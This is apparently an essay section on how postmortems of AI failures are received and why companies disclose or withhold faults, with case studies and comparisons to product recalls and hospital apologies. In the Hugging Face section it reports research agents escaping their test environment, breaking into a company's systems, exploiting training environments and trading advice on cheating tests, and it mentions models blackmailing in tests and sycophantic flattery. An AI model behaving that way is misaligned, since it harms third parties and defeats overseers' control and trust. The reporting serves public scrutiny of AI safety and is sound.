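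## How have other postmortems of AI failures been received?

People who follow AI received OpenAI's explanations of the GPT-4o update fairly well, but one case can't show how they usually respond to postmortems. Reactions to others have varied widely. Engineers and commentators welcomed Anthropic's two accounts of faults in Claude, and OpenAI's account of why its models kept mentioning goblins seems to have caused the company no trouble. xAI apologised for antisemitic posts by its chatbot but still had to answer to officials. OpenAI's report on an attack by its own AI agents gave a senator grounds for an investigation.

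### Gemini's images and Grok's posts

Google published an early postmortem in February 2024, after Gemini drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. The company stopped Gemini from making images of people, and a day later a senior vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan, explained what had gone wrong. He said Google had tuned the image tool to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range was plainly wrong, and the model had also become more cautious than the company intended. The explanation was quick and plausible, but outsiders couldn't check it, and it didn't end the criticism. Many critics already believed that Google had built its politics into the model, and Raghavan had confirmed that the company deliberately tuned it for diversity.

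On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk wrote the next day that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company apologised on July 11 in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, an update to the code around the model had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. These included not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and reflecting the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI concluded that these instructions had made Grok echo hateful posts instead of refusing to respond.

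xAI was fairly specific about what went wrong with Grok. It quoted the lines it blamed and published its new system prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. It said it had found the lines through experiments but gave no results from them, and some public evidence suggested another cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, had already reported that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In its statement, xAI blamed a different change, made on the night of July 7, though both may have contributed.

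The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanation that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Engadget reported that some of Grok's Nazi references had come without any prompting. xAI had given a similar explanation two months earlier, in May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, in a statement later added to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

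Some officials had acted before the apology. Three members of Congress wrote to Musk on July 11, according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2025). The Times of Israel reported that Poland asked the European Union to investigate and that a Turkish court banned posts that insulted President Erdogan. After the apology, the European Commission still summoned xAI's representatives to a meeting the following Tuesday, according to *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (Swindle, 2025).

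In another letter from Congress, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025) asked whether xAI had seen any signs of antisemitism before releasing the updates and, if so, "why was the update released?" OpenAI had volunteered that kind of information on May 2, when it admitted overruling its testers. But the episode evidently didn't stop the US military from doing business with xAI, since Swindle's headline also mentions a new deal between them.

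### Anthropic's two reports on Claude

Claude's failures were less dramatic, but they mattered to paying users. In August and early September 2025, users complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic first acknowledged on its status page that bugs had affected "a small percentage" of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, as Willison (2025) noted on September 9. The company promised a full explanation three days later and published it on September 17, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). That was 43 days after the earliest bug began.

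InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted some answers, and the third, in a compiler (software that translates programs for a particular chip), interfered with how the model picked its next words. At the worst hour, the first bug affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, which seems high for "a small percentage".

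Anthropic gave dates for each bug and included code. It also denied ever reducing Claude's quality because of high demand. Outsiders could not check that denial, though users could compare the dates with when they had bad experiences.

Willison was "really glad" that Anthropic had published so much detail, but said its reputation for reliability had "taken a notable hit". Clive Chan, who worked at OpenAI, congratulated the people responsible for "the debug and writeup". On the technology forum Hacker News, Mike Hearn criticised the apparent absence of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) and noted that Anthropic planned simply to rely more on model evaluations. Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's new sycophancy test. But Hearn was criticising engineering practice, and nobody quoted in these reports accused Anthropic of endangering anyone.

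Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain itself again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the complaints, this time mainly about Claude Code, lasted six weeks. By April 14, 2026, the company faced a wave of complaints about performance, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026). Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, 50 days after the first of the changes that caused the problems.

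In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company again blamed three separate changes:

- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting too long for answers. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
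- On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions. A later test found a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic published the instruction and the version numbers of the fixes, so developers could compare its account with what they had seen. It thanked the people who posted reproducible examples and reset every subscriber's usage limits, a small form of compensation. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

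Anthropic could have faced harder questions. It wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models", but it had intentionally lowered the default reasoning level after its own tests showed that doing so slightly reduced intelligence. The statement is defensible because the models themselves hadn't changed and Anthropic had told users about the new default, but someone getting worse answers would hardly care about the distinction. In September, Anthropic had also promised more sensitive evaluations, but in March its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting.

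### OpenAI's goblins

On April 29, 2026, a year to the day after its first post on GPT-4o, OpenAI explained a much less serious fault. Its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI had meant the signal to encourage playful language, but it also favoured answers with creatures in them.

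The explanation resembles the one for GPT-4o, in which a reward for something apparently harmless also trained the model to do something else, but this time OpenAI published figures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response in that personality as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI audited the reward and found that in 76.2% of datasets, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without them. The habit also grew at nearly the same rate in answers where nobody had selected the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thought this was partly because it reused the model's own answers as examples in later training.

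Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the audit, but users could see some of the behaviour for themselves. OpenAI had told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins in Codex, its programming tool, and published a command that removed the instruction.

OpenAI published a full explanation more than five months after it first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025. It also found the cause too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5, whose training had already started. The delay seems to have bothered few people. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* called the story "strange but not entirely surprising", and no official inquiry is known to have followed.

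This was better evidence for a causal explanation than OpenAI had offered in May 2025. But it is easier to be candid about goblins than about how often GPT-4o had encouraged someone to stop taking medication. Those figures would have been far more useful both to the public and to people suing the company.

### The Hugging Face reports

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were models working through long tasks without a person directing each step. The main one was an internal research model that the public couldn't use, but the break-in affected a real company, so the incident falls between an ordinary failure of a released product and a test finding.

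Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence of this on July 20, and the next day it took responsibility and promised a technical report (OpenAI, 2026). It published the report on August 26, 49 days after the main part of the attack began. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study risks from AI, published their own the same day. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and theirs was 91, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

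According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted that a team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in May, and that staff on call let the test continue after a security tool raised an alert on June 27. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI had carried on after people inside the company noticed signs of a problem.

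Critics thought OpenAI's postmortem of the Hugging Face hack still left out too much. Forlini noted that OpenAI hadn't published the prompt it gave the agents or any of the code, whereas Hugging Face had included code in a shorter account four weeks earlier. Mowshowitz, the blogger who had thanked OpenAI for its second GPT-4o post, found this one "corporate" and short on new details and reflection in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He objected that it contained essentially none of the agents' reasoning in their own words and none from employees, though OpenAI did quote some of the agents' reasoning in a separate blog post. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied "...thorough?" to OpenAI's description of its investigation as thorough on X.

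The outside report revealed more about the agents because METR and Redwood had about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and could reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done and why. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of its own investigation (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Almost all their data came from a single week. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and weren't asked to confirm it. They took no payment, and they thanked OpenAI for setting "an excellent precedent" by sharing the records.

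These limits left the account of OpenAI's own conduct largely unchecked, including the decision to let the test continue in June. Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained of "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that groups such as METR have a reason not to press the company too hard, because they need its permission to come back.

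Nolan's article was about another incident, which did more damage to OpenAI's credibility. Its agents had also used an obscure German wiki for roughly two months to trade advice on cheating in tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, less than two weeks after the technical report. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company said the incident was similar to others it had disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* criticised OpenAI for publishing categories of risk while withholding instances.

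The first state actions came before the technical report, so it can't have caused them. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*), and Alabama sent a subpoena, a legal demand for information, just before the report came out. California sent a subpoena in the autumn (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*), as did Delaware (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Both articles describe the inquiries as following the attack, not the report.

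Senator Josh Hawley's investigation is different, because he said OpenAI's own findings had prompted it. He called the company's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and demanded answers to 16 questions. This is the clearest case here of a postmortem adding to its publisher's troubles. But Hawley also objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) similarly asked why it hadn't disclosed other incidents and whether it had restricted the outside inquiry. Both complaints would presumably have been stronger if the report had been shorter.

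### What separated the welcome accounts from the others

The table compares these five postmortems with OpenAI's second post on GPT-4o. The delay runs from the start of the failure or, for the goblins, from when the company first clearly noticed it.

| Postmortem | Delay | Evidence published | Experts' response | Officials' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2025 | 8 days | Description of the process, no scores | Mostly favourable | Florida quoted the earlier post in a lawsuit |
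| Grok, July 2025 | 4 days | The instructions blamed and a new prompt | Sceptical | Letters and a European meeting |
| Claude, September 2025 | 43 days | Dates, error rates and code | Mostly favourable | None known |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | 50 days | Dates, version numbers and a test result | Favourable, from limited evidence | None known |
| Goblins, April 2026 | Over 5 months | Word counts and an audit of the reward | Little criticism | None known |
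| Hugging Face, August 2026 | 49 days | A 37-page report and records for outsiders | Critical of OpenAI's report | Subpoenas and a Senate investigation |

Six cases from three companies are too few to separate the effects of five or six possible causes. The table also includes only prominent cases, so it leaves out postmortems that nobody read and failures that companies fixed without a public explanation. Including them might change the pattern.

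Speed seems a poor explanation for how a postmortem is received. xAI answered fastest and met much suspicion, while OpenAI took months to explain the goblins and hardly anyone minded. A company under pressure to respond within days may also have to publish before it understands the fault, as OpenAI's change of diagnosis between its two GPT-4o posts suggests.

Severity better explains what officials did. They pursued xAI over hate speech and OpenAI over a break-in, but took no action over bugs or goblins. Several acted before an explanation was available, so they were responding mainly to the failures. Commentators such as Willison judged the quality of the explanation, and could praise it while still thinking the failure was bad. These judgments diverged widely over GPT-4o. Former employees thanked OpenAI for its candour in May 2025, and a year later Florida quoted one of the company's posts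 in court.

Detail helped Anthropic, but it wasn't enough for xAI, even though xAI quoted the exact lines it blamed. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was by far the longest of its three postmortems and had the worst reception. OpenAI also brought in outside investigators, but that didn't protect it from criticism. Readers could compare OpenAI's report with the investigators' fuller one, and they also objected to the limits on the investigators' work. That doesn't make outside checking a mistake, because a failure serious enough to need outside investigators will attract critics anyway.

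Reputation probably affected how postmortems were received, but not consistently. xAI's second explanation in two months was bound to meet more doubt than its first. But Willison welcomed both of Anthropic's accounts, even though the second concerned another failure to catch what users had noticed. Mowshowitz and others criticised OpenAI in August 2026 despite the goodwill it had earned in May 2025.

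The experts' reactions corresponded most closely to whether an account matched what outsiders already knew or soon learned. Anthropic told its users that they had been right to complain. xAI blamed one set of instructions, although another publicly available set looked just as bad. Less than two weeks after OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face, reporters revealed an incident the company had not disclosed. The May 2 post on GPT-4o had an easier reception at first, because six months passed before the New York Times published employees' recollections that cast doubt on part of it.

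## Why might the two kinds of disclosure be treated differently?

Even some of OpenAI's critics thanked the company for its second post on GPT-4o, while Anthropic's blackmail test was still making alarming headlines a year later. Failures in released products differ from test findings in several ways that could explain the contrasting reactions, but each explanation has exceptions.

### What helps a postmortem

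A company usually publishes a postmortem after removing the fault, so readers can be angry about what happened without worrying that it will happen to them. Companies often publish test findings on the day they release a model. When Anthropic described Claude Opus 4's whistleblowing, developers were already deciding whether to let the model run commands on their computers.

But a company can also fix a fault it finds in testing. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, and Gizmodo credited the company for the decision. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025, meanwhile, was also sycophantic. Readers may simply be rewarding a fix, or what looks like one. If so, test findings are received worse mainly because companies tend to publish them alongside a model they are selling.

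Users also find a postmortem easier to believe because they have seen the fault themselves. People had been complaining about ChatGPT's flattery for a week when OpenAI explained it. By contrast, few of Claude's users had ever seen it threaten anyone. But postmortems can also contain unwelcome news. OpenAI revealed in its postmortem that it had overruled its testers, and VentureBeat put that in its headline.

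Finally, engineers have read outage reports for years and know what to look for in one. Willison and Constellation Research both compared OpenAI's post to an outage report. General readers have no similar model for a blackmail experiment, except perhaps from films. But the familiar format mostly impresses engineers, and detailed accounts didn't stop officials from pursuing xAI over Grok or OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

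### What makes a test finding alarming

A test finding can sound like a threat still to come. Nobody knows how bad a model's blackmail could get, because it has never happened outside a test, and the next model may be more capable and have access to real email. That worry is reasonable, since developers run these tests partly to learn about future risks, but it also applies to flattery. Harlan Stewart predicted in 2025 that later models would be much better at flattery, and that prediction caused far less alarm than the blackmail finding did.

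Headlines also tend to drop the conditions of a test, as PC Gamer's did with the 84% blackmail rate. Accounts of shipped failures leave out context too. Georgetown Law listed an invented message about radio signals as a reported case, and lawyers left out OpenAI's words "in this update". But such omissions distort a test finding more, because the conditions are a large part of the finding. "Claude blackmails engineers" is badly misleading without the fictional company and the forced choice, while "ChatGPT flattered its users" is still true without any details.

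However, a shipped failure carries more legal risk than a test with a fictional engineer, because it can harm real people, who can sue. Most of that risk comes from the failure rather than the postmortem, since the families suing OpenAI already had the chat logs. But if a system card reports a test finding and the model later hurts someone in the same way, the card would help show that the company knew of the danger, though the company could also argue that it had warned people.

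### The company's choice

Even if the public treated both kinds of disclosure alike, companies would have different incentives to make them. Suppose a company knows of a fault and wants only to minimise its expected penalty. Let *D* be the penalty for disclosing the fault, *E* the penalty if someone else exposes it, and *p* the chance that someone does. The expected penalty for staying silent is *p* × *E*, so the company discloses when *D* is less than *p* × *E*.

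The table uses invented penalties of 4 for disclosing and 10 for exposure.

| Situation | Chance of exposure | Average cost of silence | Cost of disclosing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failure everyone has seen | 100% | 10 | 4 | Disclose |
| A fault that may well leak | 40% | 4 | 4 | No difference |
| A laboratory finding | 10% | 1 | 4 | Stay silent |

The company explains the failure that everyone has seen and hides the laboratory finding, although the penalties are the same for both. Disclosing the laboratory finding would carry the smaller expected penalty if the penalty for disclosure fell below 1, the penalty for exposure rose above 40, or the chance of exposure rose above 40%. Outside evaluators who are free to publish would increase that chance, as would employees who talk to reporters or researchers who run their own tests on released models.

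The model can also be applied to separate parts of OpenAI's May 2 post. The company had little to gain from staying silent about the flattery, because users had already seen it. Few people outside OpenAI knew about the testers' unease, so under the model the company would have mentioned it only if it thought a leak was fairly likely. Employees talked to the New York Times six months later, and OpenAI may have expected that. It may also have had reasons for candour that the model leaves out.

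Anthropic fits the simple model less well, since it keeps publishing findings that outsiders might never have discovered. It may do this partly because it benefits from a reputation for honesty. If *B* is that benefit, the company discloses when *D* − *B* is less than *p* × *E*, so in the laboratory example *B* would have to be more than 3. Anthropic listed its focus on safety among the reasons for its growth. It may also care about the public's interests, not only its own.

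A company also chooses how hard to look for faults. *Before It's Too Late*, a study of delayed product recalls, models a profit-maximising manufacturer that decides how much to investigate and when to recall, and finds support for the model in car industry data. In the model, the manufacturer considers delaying a recall when it notices the defect early, presumably because most of the product's sales are still to come. An AI developer that finds a fault before release is in a similar position, since it has not yet sold the product at all.

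Suppose a new test has a 20% chance of revealing a fault, and the company has promised to publish whatever it finds. With the same penalties, the expected penalty from running the test is 0.8 (20% of 4). If the company skips the test, others might still expose the fault, so the expected penalty is 0.2 (20% of 10% of 10). The company is therefore better off skipping the test unless an early warning is worth more than 0.6 to it on average, for instance because the fault is easier to fix early. Harsh reactions to test findings could thus discourage testing as well as disclosure.

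### When silence looks bad

In the simple model, nobody draws conclusions from silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if people do, silence may not protect a company at all. Suppose every AI developer has run the same safety test, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and nobody can lie about a score. If customers assume a silent developer scored 50, the average, every developer above 50 will publish. The developers still silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the developers with the worst scores have nothing to gain by publishing.

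Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that the process can stop early if customers don't know whether a company has any information. If only half the developers have run the test, a silent one may have a bad score or no score. With the same spread of scores, developers scoring below about 41 can hide among those that never ran the test. If nine in ten have run it, only those below about 24 can hide. Developers may also stay silent because publishing would harm them. If bad headlines from publishing would hurt a developer as much as losing 10 points, developers scoring below 20 will stay silent even when everyone knows they have a score.

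After the rollback, OpenAI was close to the situation that Grossman and Milgrom described. The failure was public and people could assume that the company had investigated it, so silence would have looked like hiding something worse. Test findings are closer to Dye's case, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. System cards help a little. OpenAI faced criticism for releasing GPT-4.1 without one, but few readers would notice one missing test in a 120-page card. If every developer had to report on a fixed list of tests, readers could easily spot an omission, though developers could still keep quiet about tests that weren't on the list.

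### Breaking your own bad news

In crisis communication research, "stealing thunder" means that an organisation reveals its own bad news before anyone else does. Researchers often study it with invented stories. *Should the shady steal thunder?*, for example, tested eight versions of a crisis on 273 Dutch participants, or about 34 people per version. The versions differed in who broke the news, whether the organisation had a good reputation beforehand, and whether the problem was a harmful product or immoral conduct. The researchers measured trust and willingness to buy, though what people say they would buy may not match what they do buy.

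*Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder worked when participants weren't explicitly aware of the message's persuasive intent. AI developers can't assume their readers will be unaware of it, because some people already suspect Anthropic of dramatising its findings. A postmortem has a persuasive purpose too, but readers may notice it less when the company is confirming their complaints.

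There is less evidence from real crises. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of cases from Western and non-Western cultures. In each pair, one organisation had announced its own bad news first and the other had not. They concluded that the strategy may work differently, or less powerfully, in different cultures.

These studies compare news that comes from the organisation with the same news from someone else. In the model's terms, they compare *D* with *E* and support the assumption that *D* is often smaller. They don't cover the case where the news never comes out and the company loses no trust over it, which is the most likely alternative for many test findings.

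OpenAI's admission about the testers was a case of "stealing thunder", or disclosing one's own bad news before others do, but its account of the flattery was not, because users had already reported it. A company's lawyers may well advise against such admissions. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that report their own violations, describes well-established tensions between lawyers and crisis teams. Crisis specialists recommend quick and full disclosure, but organisations often hesitate or stay silent because they fear legal and social consequences.

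### Early and late recalls

Product recalls are a closer comparison, because some companies recall a product after finding a defect themselves, while others wait for complaints, accidents or an official order. Researchers call the first kind proactive and the second passive. They often compare the two with event studies, which measure how far a company's share price moved beyond what would be expected from the wider market's movement.

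In a 2009 American study, Chen, Ganesan and Liu found that investors reacted worse to proactive recalls of consumer products than to passive ones. Shares fell by an abnormal 0.6% after the 24 proactive recalls but did not fall significantly after the 65 passive ones. The researchers thought investors took an early recall as a sign of larger losses ahead. The alarm over AI test findings is similar, because people treat a company's early warning as a sign that the problem must be serious.

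In *The financial impact of product recall announcements in China*, Zhao, Li and Flynn (2013) found the opposite in 42 recalls between 2002 and 2011. They divided each abnormal price change by the share's usual variation. On the day after the announcement, the resulting average was −0.45 for proactive recalls and −1.10 for passive ones, a difference that was only weakly significant. They suggested that Chinese investors saw an early recall as responsible, or as a sign of a minor defect.

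However, Zhao and colleagues can't really separate the effect of early recalls from that of car recalls, because all 19 proactive recalls came from the car industry and 22 of the 23 passive ones from other industries. The passive group included milk powder tainted with melamine, an industrial chemical that can kill people, so investors may have been reacting to poisoned food more than to the timing. Older American studies, which Zhao and colleagues also review, have conflicting findings on whether government-ordered recalls cost shareholders more than voluntary ones.

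Being the first to disclose a problem can also be costly. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022) examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% came in clusters, with an average of 7.6 recalls following the first. The first recall in a cluster brought a share-price penalty up to 67% larger than later ones did. If a later recall cost a company 1% of its market value, leading the cluster could cost it up to 1.67%. The penalty also grew with the time since the previous cluster.

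Similarly, the first headlines about blackmail focused on Anthropic alone, although other companies' models later also resorted to blackmail in tests. A developer that expected to be singled out might wait for a rival to publish first, and if every developer waited, nobody would publish. Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing to release results from the same tests on the same day.

Other research has found benefits for companies that act early. *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) studied American car recalls from 2010 to 2015. It found that waiting behind competitors helped companies, but with diminishing returns, while going first had advantages for sales. Customers and investors may therefore react differently to the same recall. *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a Marketing Science Institute summary of an analysis of 280 recalls, lists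 voluntary initiation among the best strategies for a company's long-term value. A two-day fall in the share price may be a poor indicator of that long-term value.

The evidence on product recalls is unsettled. According to Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in *Product Recall*, nobody has combined the results in a meta-analysis, and reported share-price reactions range from a gain of 6.06% to a loss of 17.36%. Most of the marketing research they reviewed concerns cars, food and consumer goods in the United States.

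These results apply only loosely to AI. A carmaker that recalls a model has to pay for repairs, which accounts for part of the fall in its share price, while an AI developer can often change its model for everyone at once. Even a proactive recall involves products that customers already own, but an AI developer can find a fault before anyone has used the model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in 2025, so researchers can't measure how the stock market reacted to that year's disclosures.

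### Hospitals that admit errors

Hospitals have tested whether admitting a mistake leads to more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering them compensation. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (2010) compares the health system's records from before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Total liability costs fell by 59%.

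The programme may not have caused all of the improvement, because malpractice claims were declining across Michigan in the later years of the study. The health system also had its own insurance company, which made it easier to settle quickly.

*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) followed four Massachusetts hospitals that introduced similar programmes and compared them with hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not worsen at any of them. This result is less impressive than the Michigan one but more believable, because the study had a better comparison. An earlier study of such programmes, *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017), found that only 5% of the incidents led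 to claims or lawsuits. Most incidents (91%) did not qualify for compensation.

The psychiatrist Timothy Lesaca gives a more recent example in *Medical apology laws don’t reduce malpractice lawsuits* (2026). He reports that after a Tennessee hospital started such a programme, claims fell by 42% and defence costs by 58% compared with the rest of the state.

Apologies alone have a weaker record. Thirty-nine American states have laws that keep a doctor's apology out of a later malpractice trial, in the hope that more apologies will lead to fewer lawsuits. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) studied eight years of claims against 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws made no substantial difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery, but for the others they made lawsuits more likely and increased the average payment.

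The likely reason is that surgical patients are more often aware of the risks, and so may already suspect that something has gone wrong. Other patients may learn of a mistake only from the apology. This is the closest parallel in medicine to the two kinds of AI disclosure. A postmortem is like an apology to a patient who already knows about the injury, and a test finding is like an apology to one who had no idea. The parallel is inexact because the second patient has been injured and can sue, while a problem found in testing may not have hurt anyone.

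Other research complicates this. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a study by Ho and Liu that found malpractice payments were 13% lower in states with apology laws. Ho and Liu used a national database of cases that ended in a payment, so their figure can't show whether the laws led more patients to sue. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2002 to encourage hospitals to disclose errors. According to *Breaking the Silence*, a study of why nurses don't report errors, the number of claims per 1,000 admissions there didn't change, but claims that followed a disclosure ended in much higher settlements. The higher settlements may partly reflect worse injuries.

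Hospitals with full programmes also investigate the mistakes they admit, explain them to the patient and offer money when the hospital was at fault. Lesaca cites a 2024 survey in which 78% of patients wanted an explanation and assurance that the hospital was working to prevent further harm. OpenAI's posts contained an explanation and promises, but no offer of compensation to people the update had hurt. The company therefore can't expect the fall in lawsuits that Michigan saw. A doctor also usually admits a mistake to one patient or family, whereas OpenAI did so publicly, and lawyers have since quoted its admission in lawsuits.
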